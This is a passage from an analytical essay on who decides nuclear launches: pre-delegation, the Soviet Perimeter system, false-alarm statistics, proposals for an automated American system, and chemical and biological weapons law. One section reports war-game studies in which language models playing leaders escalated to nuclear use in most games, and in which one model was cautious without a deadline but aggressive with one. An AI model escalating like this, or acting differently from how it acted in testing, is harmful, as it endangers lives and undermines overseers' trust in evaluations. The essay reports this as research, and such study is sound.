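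From 1957 to 1968, a standing order codenamed "Furtherance" provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The response would have struck China even if China had taken no part in the attack. In October 1968, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers all recommended changing the order, and he agreed. The new instructions allowed retaliation against one country alone and required a conventional response to a conventional attack.

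Later presidents withdrew most or all of these authorities, but the date is uncertain because the records remain secret. In 1993 Blair presumed that some were still in force. Knight-Boyle reports that the last formal one appears to have ended in 1992, when the head of North American air defence lost the authority to use low-yield weapons against attacking aircraft and missiles. Submarine crews kept the physical ability to fire without a code from shore until 1997, when the Pentagon finished installing a lock on their missiles. Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that the public could not know whether any pre-delegation survived. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that the withdrawal came from a gradual recognition that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications had also reduced the benefits.

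### Cuba, 1962

The Soviet Union faced the same problem with its distant force in Cuba in 1962. Along with longer-range missiles, it secretly sent close to a hundred nuclear warheads for cruise missiles, short-range Luna rockets and light bombers. In September the general staff drafted an order that would have let the local commander, General Issa Pliyev, use the tactical weapons against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, did not sign it. During the crisis in October, Moscow forbade Pliyev to use any nuclear weapon without its approval.

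Whether Pliyev had the authority to use nuclear weapons before that is disputed. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped to plan the operation, told a conference in Havana in 1992 that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given Pliyev that authority in person that summer. The unsigned draft suggests that Moscow hesitated to put this permission in writing. As far as the record shows, the warheads had no code locks, so if an invasion had cut off Pliyev's troops, only Moscow's ban would have prevented them from using the weapons.

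On 27 October 1962, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew were exhausted by heat and bad air and had lost touch with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped to calm him. The submarine then surfaced.

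Other veterans of the flotilla have doubted that Savitsky came close to firing. They also disagree about what his orders allowed, since the written rules required Moscow's permission but some officers remembered looser spoken instructions before they sailed. The evidence does not clearly support the popular account in which three officers had to agree and Arkhipov alone voted no. In every version, the decision whether to fire rested for a few hours with officers on a submarine instead of the Kremlin, which nobody in Moscow had intended.

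### Britain, Pakistan and North Korea

On taking office, a British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-missile submarines. Each letter is kept sealed in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if an attack has destroyed the British government and killed both the prime minister and the deputies named to decide instead. The prime minister's options reportedly include ordering the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join an allied navy or to use their own judgment. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, and none has become public.

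A letter that orders retaliation is a central decision made in advance, without knowledge of the attack, whereas one that leaves the matter to the commander's judgment is full pre-delegation. The second would be hard to reconcile with Britain's promise of "human political control". The crew could carry out either instruction because, as Narang notes, British submarines carry everything needed to launch. He counts Britain among the states that delegate in peacetime and attributes this to confidence in its crews and procedures.

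In his view, Pakistan would delegate early in a crisis. Its army is weaker than India's, and it relies on nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion. One of those weapons is the Nasr, a short-range missile for use near the front. In peacetime Pakistan keeps its warheads and delivery systems apart, under tight central control. If Indian forces mobilised, it would probably assemble the Nasr missiles and prepare to move them towards the border. The national leadership would still formally have to authorise their use, but there might then be few physical controls to stop a battery from firing without that authorisation. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that at least this part of the force must be able to fire if its communications fail. Otherwise, India could neutralise it by attacking the communications.

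Because the arrangements are secret, Narang infers much of this from Pakistan's strategy. He allows that Pakistan might keep the batteries in secure places until late in a war. If he is right, crews with little experience of handling live nuclear weapons would receive them at the most dangerous time. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that systems that enable lower commanders to fire early in a crisis make nuclear use more likely, even when neither side has crossed the other's declared red lines.

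A North Korean law of September 2022 gives command of the nuclear forces to the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. If a hostile attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan drawn up beforehand. It does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers with standing orders would. Three years earlier, Narang had argued that Kim would be rational to let his crews fire without further orders once he had ordered the weapons assembled, because an enemy could easily jam his communications. By publishing the rule, North Korea warns its enemies that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear strike. But Feaver and Geers note that revealing too much about such a scheme helps an enemy to defeat it.

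### The costs of each choice

States can therefore decentralise nuclear decisions, and several have. Whether they should depends partly on which alternatives they can afford. Communications that could survive every imaginable attack would be enormously expensive and may be impossible to build, while pre-delegation costs almost nothing. Feaver and Geers add that pre-delegation is quicker than presidential succession, which runs from the vice-president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and that few of these successors would know the war plans. A president can also set narrow conditions for using the delegated authority and take it back if communications recover.

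Feaver and Geers mainly object that a commander who may act without the president must have everything needed to send a valid order, so he can make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. Locks cannot prevent this, because the arrangement exists for a time when no code will come from above. The conditions for using this authority are also hard to write, since strict ones may not fit the war that happens and loose ones leave too much to the interpretation of a commander like LeMay. They find the case for delegation strongest for defensive weapons such as nuclear anti-aircraft missiles, which have only moments to work and would explode mostly over American and Canadian territory, whereas an offensive weapon would land on the enemy and increase the pressure to escalate.

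Central control is also risky, because an enemy who kills one leader or cuts a few communication links may disarm the whole force. A state that fears this has a reason to fire before it happens. The deadline in Blair's timetable follows from that fear as well as from the exposed silos. The open evidence suggests that China accepts the risk. Narang places it among the states that wait longest to give their forces the ability to fire, possibly until after an enemy nuclear strike. Waiting that long requires confidence that enough weapons and communications will survive, and nobody can fully test such a system before a war.

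Blair argued that the United States could move in the same direction by scrapping its silo-based missiles, giving up launch on warning and relying on submarines that can wait months for an order. He would have spent the money first on protecting the president's communications. The proposal would relieve the president of the short deadline without giving any general the authority to fire. But the United States would give up prompt retaliation, which supporters of the present system think strengthens deterrence.

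### Perimeter

The Soviet Union sought another way to retaliate if it lost its leaders. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, was a system for sending a launch order to the surviving missiles when nobody in Moscow could. Its designers began work in the 1970s, and several accounts, including IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, date its entry into service to 1985. Most public knowledge of it comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and engineers, who disagree about how much of the launch decision a person had to make.

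Two accounts agree that Perimeter did not run by itself at all times. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, based his description on interviews with people who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed some details. He wrote that in a crisis, the general staff would send a special radio station near Moscow part of the unlock codes it otherwise kept from lower commanders. The station could then produce a valid launch order without further help. According to Gizmodo, Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, likewise told Wired that a high-ranking person had to switch the system on.

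Once active, Perimeter watched for signs of nuclear explosions. Yarynich listed seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. Grunge's *Inside Russia's Doomsday Machine* quotes a 1992 interview in which General Varfolomei Korobushin mentioned light, radioactivity and overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure from a blast. Combining signals guards against mistakes, since an earthquake shakes the ground but gives off no flash or radiation. The system also checked its links to the general staff. If they still worked, somebody in authority was presumably alive to decide. If they had failed and there were signs of an explosion, that counted as evidence that the leadership had died.

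The order would then go to rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the command to fire. American intelligence watched a test on 13 November 1984 but did not at first recognise what it was. In Blair's reconstruction, the radio station sent an order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a large SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew from its silo towards Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast.

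In Blair's account, people had little to do after activation. A small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures", the apparatus composed and sent the launch order, and the missiles fired without action by their local crews. Other accounts leave more to the duty officers. Yarynich said that authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker if the system was on, a nuclear weapon had struck and the links to the general staff were dead. *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen, describes the officers checking three criteria: activation, lost contact with the leadership and a confirmed nuclear strike. If all were met, they "had to authorize" the launch of the command rockets. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, places three such officers beneath the Ural Mountains, far from the radio station near Moscow in Blair's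 account. Klare (2020), in *'Skynet' Revisited*, an article against automating American nuclear command, says that the system informed launch officers of an attack and they decided whether to fire.

These descriptions may concern different parts or stages of the system. All of them involve people, but they differ on whether those people could refuse. The rule in The Citizen's account allowed the officers to check whether the criteria were met, but not to question whether retaliation was right. If Yarynich was correct, an officer in the bunker could have declined to act, and at that moment he would have held more power than any surviving general outside it. But he would have had only the sensors' readings and a dead communications line to go on, with no independent way to check either.

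According to a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who doubted a warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the missiles were real and killed him. This would explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, which made no sense if it was meant to deter the Americans. But both veterans had worked on the project and had reason to present it well. Blair saw a danger in the same feature, because the general staff would activate the system in a crisis, when the risk of an accidental launch was higher. Klare cites Russian media reports that Perimeter still exists and now uses some form of AI, but outsiders cannot check this.

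Blair called American pre-delegation the United States' own doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". The United States and the Soviet Union were both preparing for nuclear explosions on their own soil and lost contact with their leaders. The United States let generals decide whether to launch, which kept the decision with people but gave up central control. Soviet field commanders had no such authority. The Soviet general staff decided when to switch on Perimeter, and central control would then have depended on sensors, radio links and a few officers underground.

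## The argument for keeping nuclear decisions with human leaders

Fear of losing the national leadership led Eisenhower to delegate nuclear authority to generals, and led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. The opposing view is that a person at the top of the state should decide on any nuclear launch, even at the risk that an enemy kills that person first. It rests on five premises:

- A wrongful nuclear attack would do vast harm that nobody could undo.
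- Nuclear attacks are too rare for engineers to train or test a machine on them.
- Because attacks are so rare, most alarms are false.
- Waiting costs little if enough weapons would survive a first strike.
- Only a leader who answers for the outcome may take such a decision.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A killing by an autonomous drone is also irreversible, so this premise depends on scale and on the chance to correct a mistake. A commander who learns that a drone has struck the wrong vehicle can ground the others. Nobody can recall a nuclear missile, and the enemy's reply could arrive before anyone knew the launch was a mistake. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) contrasts this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped around a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, but the market recovered. Klare fears a "flash war", in which each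 state's warning software misclassifies the other's precautions as preparations to attack and triggers precautions of its own, until both sides launch.

High stakes, though, are a reason to let a person or a machine decide according to which of the two would make fewer mistakes. If a machine would launch wrongly less often than a president, the size of the harm would be a reason to use it. Failing to deter a real attack would also do vast harm. The high stakes therefore support human control only when combined with claims about how well machines would perform and what a state would gain from their speed.

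### Too few attacks to learn from

Machine-learning systems find patterns in examples, but the only nuclear attacks were the two on Japan in 1945. Klare quotes an assessment that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive strike. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed an automatic American retaliation system, but conceded that a computer cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go. In a reply, *Whither Skynet?*, O’Brien (2019) adds that Go players can see every stone on the board. An enemy preparing to attack would feed American sensors misleading data, and the fighting would then destroy some of the sensors and communication links.

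The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggressiveness. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

In a later War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin point out that the present warning system already collects a great deal of data, which could train software for narrow parts of the task, such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. Leaders also lack experience of nuclear war. American presidents do not take part in the regular command exercises, so for them a real attack would be, in the article's words, "on-the-job training at its worst".

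Human analysts can also fail when they already have the evidence. O'Brien recalls that in 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship Aleksandrovsk at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island without this evidence. O'Brien therefore wants software to sort intelligence, but not to decide on a launch.

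Recognising a launch is a smaller task than deciding whether it is part of an attack and how to respond. The shortage of examples affects those decisions for both machines and people, but a person can draw on knowledge that doesn't come from sensors, such as whether the two countries have a quarrel that might lead to war.

### Language models in simulated crises

War games can supply some of the missing evidence. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself.

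The games ran to 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The options were described in words, without numbers showing their rank. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing one side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side was told.

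In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, and 76 per cent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear move, which could be just a signal, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

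GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game to the other models. In games that ended at a fixed turn, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won 75 per cent of them. An engineer who had tested it only without a deadline would have judged it cautious. A real nuclear warning would leave only minutes to decide. Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

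The 95 per cent figure may include games in which a model only threatened nuclear use. Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above the actual use of tactical weapons, and he counts that rung and everything above it as tactical use. In one game, Claude described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". King's College London's own announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, reports the 95 per cent as threats of nuclear strikes.

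The sample is also small, and the paper was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes as a limitation that all the games were in English. The prompts may have encouraged aggression, since they described one leader as tolerant of risk and warned in some scenarios that the opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games, so the results cannot show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that it found the models significantly more aggressive.

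The games used general-purpose models to play national leaders and did not test whether the models could recognise a false alarm. The results are more relevant to officials who might ask such a model for advice in a crisis than to purpose-built warning systems. They also show how hard it would be to certify any system by simulation, because changing the scenario can reverse the system's behaviour and nobody knows which scenario a real war would resemble.

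### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, the American warning system reported a large Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training tape into an operational computer. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, since a realistic tape supplies the same data as an attack would. Officers had to look beyond those data to find the error, and they checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. A machine with direct links to the stations might also have flagged the contradiction, if its designers had foreseen the need for such a check.

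In June 1980, a failing computer chip twice put false reports of incoming missiles on American screens within a few days. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers shown did not make sense as an attack, and the sensors had again detected no missiles.

In the best-known case, a Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile attack on 26 September 1983, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong. Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to report the warning to his superiors, whereas Klare writes that he waited and then told them he believed it was a computer error. Petrov later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, far too few for a first strike, and that he did not trust it because it was new.

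### How far to believe an alarm

Even an excellent sensor gives mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack is under way on one in 10,000 of the occasions when a warning system checks for one. The sensor detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks, which is its sensitivity, and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the occasions when there is no attack. In 10 million checks there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would report 999 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms in the other 9,999,000 checks. The chance that any one alarm is true is therefore

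999 / (999 + 9,999) ≈ 9%.

Adding a second sensor of the same quality changes the result if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both would then give a false alarm only once in a million checks (0.001 × 0.001), or about 10 times in all, while both would detect 998 of the attacks. But if the sensors share data or software, one fault can cause errors in both.

| Sensors reporting an attack | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
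|---|---|---|---|
| One | 999 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Two, with independent errors | 998 | 10 | 99% |
| Two, where a shared fault causes a tenth of each one's false alarms | 998 | about 1,010 | 50% |
| Two that always err together | 999 | 9,999 | 9% |

A modest overlap undoes most of the benefit. This is why the American system requires two different kinds of sensor, and why the 1979 tape, which imitated the data from every sensor at once, was dangerous. In a later article, Lowther and McGiffin propose that several algorithms "of differing design" should have to agree before a warning goes forward, with a person stepping in when they disagree. That would catch a programming error in one of them. But algorithms trained on the same records or using data from the same satellite could make the same mistake, so they would agree and no person would step in.

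The starting figure of one in 10,000 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. With one check a day, it would mean an attack about every 27 years, far more often than history suggests. If the figure were one in a million, a single alarm would be true about 0.1 per cent of the time. In a grave crisis, at one in a hundred, the same alarm would be true about 91 per cent of the time. The figure has to come from a political judgment, such as the one Petrov made when he asked himself whether the Americans would start a war with five missiles, because no sensor can supply it.

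A supporter of automation can answer that a computer would do this arithmetic better than a frightened official, who may forget how rare attacks are. That is true once somebody has given the computer a starting figure for how rare they are. Klare worries that a president under pressure would accept the computer's assessment. The calculation counts against launching on a single alarm, whether a person or a computer decides. It favours a human decision only if the human has the time and freedom to doubt the alarm.

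### What luck proves

The fact that none of these alarms led to a launch is weak evidence that human judgment works, though people often cite it. Suppose each of the four alarms had carried a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. All four would still have passed harmlessly about 20 per cent of the time, so a run of four cannot rule out even a very high risk. Including other false alarms would strengthen the evidence, but officers dismissed many of them before any leader came close to a decision. Payne adds that the record suffers from survivorship bias, because scholars can study only crises that ended without nuclear use. The restraint they observe might fail under pressure that no leader has yet faced.

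Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported the attack as real. His superiors might also have doubted it. Another officer on the same shift might have trusted the new system.

The incidents prove that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not expect, and that a person has recognised a failure that the software did not detect. This is a reason to keep someone in a position to object. However, the incidents do not show how often that person would be right, so they cannot tell us whether a person would make fewer errors than a machine.

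### What waiting costs

A human decision takes time, and the danger of that delay depends on what the enemy can destroy in the meantime. If enough of the country's forces would survive an attack, as American missile submarines should, the leader can wait for better evidence and retaliate afterwards. Lin warns that AI combined with advanced sensors might make submarines easier to locate, so this assumption may not hold as technology changes.

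A simple rule combines the risk of error with the cost of delay. Let *q* be the machine's chance of making a wrongful attack, *h* the human's chance, *L* the loss from such an attack and *D* the expected cost of waiting for the human. The machine's mistakes cost *qL* on average. The human's cost *hL*, and waiting adds *D*. A state should therefore delegate only if *qL* is less than *hL* + *D*, or

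(*q* − *h*)*L* < *D*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that using a warship's automatic gun in a sea battle instead of relying on a sailor adds one chance in a thousand of shooting down an airliner and killing 200 people. The left side is then 0.2 deaths per engagement. Missiles arrive within seconds, so a sailor who had to approve each shot would often be too late to stop one. If that happened half the time and each hit killed 30 of the crew, *D* would be 15 deaths, and the captain should leave the gun on automatic. In peacetime, when perhaps one approaching object in a thousand is a missile, *D* falls to 0.015 deaths and the rule favours the sailor.

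Suppose the machine's yearly chance of wrongly launching nuclear weapons is only one in a million higher than the president's. If a wrongful launch would start a war that killed 100 million people, the left side is 100 expected deaths a year. *D* is close to zero if the submarines survive, because retaliation tomorrow would punish the attacker as severely as retaliation now. A prompt launch could save lives only by destroying missiles that the enemy had not yet fired. On these assumptions, the president should decide, even though the machine is almost as reliable.

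The rule gives human judgment no value of its own. If a machine made fewer mistakes than a president, *q* − *h* would be negative, and under the rule the state should delegate even if waiting had no downside.

### The case for an automatic American system

*D* need not be small. Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving American leaders too little time. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive, and ballistic missiles later cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy the command system before anyone detected them. An enemy who believed that a surprise attack could prevent retaliation would have more reason to try one.

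*D*, the expected harm from waiting, then includes a greater chance of war. Suppose that relying on a slow human decision raised the yearly chance of a nuclear attack by one in 100,000, and that the attack, like a wrongful launch, would kill 100 million people. *D* would be 1,000 expected deaths a year, ten times the expected deaths from the machine's extra mistakes, and the rule would favour the machine. Because the death toll is the same in both cases, the rule only compares the machine's extra chance of a wrongful launch with the extra chance of an attack if the state relies on a human. Both probabilities are very small, and nobody can measure either of them.

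Lowther and McGiffin considered three remedies besides AI. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could threaten its rivals with equally short warning, hoping to drive them to negotiate. The fourth option was a command system based on AI. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, assess it, decide which response fitted and direct the forces. It would go further than Perimeter by choosing the response itself. They acknowledged that the failures of AI were "numerous", and wrote that they cared more about the country finding some answer to the shrinking decision time than about which one it chose.

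Their later article gives the system two modes. In manual mode, it would speed up the warning and show the president the prepared response that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. The president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the enemy so. They say this avoids giving AI the power to decide, because the president has already decided. Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed entrusting a computer with the launch decision, but the automatic mode comes very close to that.

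O'Brien disputes that warning times are shrinking. He writes that hypersonic gliders are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles over long routes, so they give leaders more time, even though their targets are harder to predict. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger but have been one for decades. He also names cheaper ways to protect the president's ability to decide, such as more mobile command posts, sealed letters like Britain's for submarine captains, and mid-air refuelling for the next presidential aircraft. These measures would lower *D* without raising *q*, though the sealed letters would give up some central control.

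Automation could also raise *q* in ways that tests on one country's system would miss. If Russia or China automated its own system in reply, that system and the American one could set each other off, causing what Klare calls a flash war. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, called himself as strong a supporter of military AI as anyone could find, but Klare reports that he answered "No. We do not" to the claim that the United States needed an automatic launch system. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Pentagon was giving priority to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat".

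### Making a threat believable

An automatic system might also help a state threaten others. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that handing the launch decision to a machine could work the same way, and tested the idea in three survey experiments.

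Respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, the warning was ambiguous. In another, Putin threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon against targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries, but he would make the final decision himself. In a third, he made the same threat but added that an AI system would launch the weapon automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

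The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the British public. All of them read the ambiguous warning, then about half read one explicit threat and the rest read the other. After the ambiguous warning, 35 per cent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either sort, 56 per cent did. Automation added 12.3 percentage points to the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use. It also raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by over 13 points, and the share who strongly opposed crossing the line from 10.9 to 20 per cent.

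The automated threat was strongly worded, stating that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed that phrase. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, put all three versions to 117 members of the British Parliament. On average, they put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at 39.1 per cent when the threat was automated and 38.5 per cent when Putin controlled it, a negligible difference. They also did not think an accident was significantly more likely with automation. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the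 politicians were less certain of their estimates for a new technology, or thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to justify to voters.

These results offer limited support for automation. Politicians matter more than the public in such a crisis, and the effect on them was modest and inconsistent. Survey answers about an imaginary war may not predict what a government would do in a real one. All respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, and those given the automated version read that it had confirmed the system was on. A real government might be unable to prove that it had given up control of the launch decision, and without proof, automation would add little to the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves warn against adopting such systems. The scenario also shows how a system that supporters defend as protection against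 a first strike could help an invader keep what it had taken.

### Who answers for the decision

The remaining premise is that people who can be held accountable should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes than a president. O'Brien cites the argument in a 1970s IBM training document that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Schwartz and Horowitz quote two scholars, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who expect AI to help with many nuclear tasks but still want "accountable humans" to make the moral judgment on nuclear use. This premise is narrower than the objection to any machine deciding to kill, since it concerns a decision on behalf of a whole country that could destroy that country and others.

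Accountability can matter before a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, because people who will have to answer for a decision have a reason to hesitate over it and ask for evidence. It may mean little after a nuclear war, when there might be no court, parliament or electorate left to judge the leader.

Lowther and McGiffin's later article raises a harder objection by proposing that a president, soon after taking office, work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The president would be as accountable for those choices as for an order given during an attack, and would have more time and better advice than a few minutes on the telephone allow. Anyone who accepts a British prime minister's sealed letter already accepts a nuclear decision made in advance.

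But a president who chooses in advance can judge only a hypothetical attack. The "Furtherance" order, which could have led to a strike on China even if China was uninvolved, had that weakness. Lowther and McGiffin's system would carry out the response prepared for the scenario most similar to the attack it detected. If the real attack resembled none of the scenarios, the software's measure of similarity would determine which country to strike and how hard, and the president would have to answer for a choice they had never considered. Accountability therefore supports a decision by a leader who knows the particular case, but it gives no reason for that leader to decide alone, since several people can answer for a decision as well as one can.

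## Chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction

Reserving the decision to use a weapon for an accountable leader makes sense only if the leader may sometimes lawfully use it. Nearly every state has renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so a principle written for nuclear weapons does not simply extend to all weapons of mass destruction.

### The 1948 definition

The usual definition of WMD comes from the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments, which had to specify which weapons fell outside its remit. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), the commission's 1948 resolution listed nuclear, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as any future weapons of comparable destructive effect.

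The commission's definition lists existing weapons by type but covers future weapons by their effect. The commission also heard a proposal based on effect alone. TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date* quotes an American adviser, Franklin Lindsay, who would have included any invention that could do as much damage as an epidemic or a natural disaster. His definition would exclude a single mustard-gas shell, which the commission's definition includes.

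Governments have never agreed on a single definition of "weapon of mass destruction". The scholar Seth Carus found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone, according to Zachary Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies.

### No lawful decision to centralise

The 1925 Geneva Protocol outlawed the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, does the same for chemical weapons, explicitly forbids their use and obliges parties to destroy their stocks. The president of a state that has joined these treaties therefore cannot lawfully authorise a chemical or biological attack, and the attack would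 be a crime even if the decision were reserved for the president.

The law on nuclear weapons is less settled. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its five nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament but sets no date. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons binds only its members, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. Nuclear powers assume in their planning that some uses would be lawful. No treaty specifically bans radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Kallenborn thinks they would cause more disruption than death.

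A state that has renounced chemical and biological weapons also avoids the always/never problem. It does not need the weapons to work, so it can lock them up as tightly as it likes until it destroys them.

### What is left to control

Destroying chemical weapons takes years, and someone has to guard them in the meantime. Libya, Russia and the United States missed the extended deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical stocks, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, a summary of General Assembly votes in 2024. The conventions also let states keep small quantities of dangerous agents for protective research, such as testing masks and vaccines. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. Preventing such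 a release depends on locks, inventories and staff vetting, not on rules about who may order an attack.

Some states keep these weapons unlawfully. In the same 2024 session, the General Assembly adopted a resolution, by 161 votes to 9 with 15 abstentions, condemning the use of chemical weapons since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom. International inspectors had verified the destruction of Syria's 27 declared production facilities but still could not consider its declaration accurate and complete.

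Outsiders want a government with chemical weapons to disarm, but until it does, they also want it to keep them under firm control. In a 2012 Washington Post poll cited by Kallenborn, only 17 per cent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria's civil war. Support rose to 63 per cent if the government used chemical weapons on its own people and to 70 per cent if it lost control of them. But a government that denies having such weapons cannot explain who commands them, so other states have little chance of checking whether they are under control.

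Autonomous weapons could also be used to disperse chemical or biological agents. The conventions cover equipment designed to deliver the agents as well as the agents themselves, so a drone built to spray nerve gas would be illegal whether a person or a machine chose its target. A crop-spraying drone is legal unless someone fills it with a toxic agent for an attack. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of the UN inspectors in Iraq, told the US Senate in *Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs in Iraq* (2002) that the country was developing aerial sprayers, possibly for remotely piloted aircraft.

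A commander can control an ordinary autonomous weapon by limiting where and when it operates, but these limits are much weaker for chemical and biological weapons because wind or infection can carry the agent outside the area. Duelfer also testified that Iraq understood how some methods of dispersal would hide an attack's origin. A leader who expects that nobody will trace an attack has less reason to hesitate before ordering it.

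### Iraq's missiles in 1991

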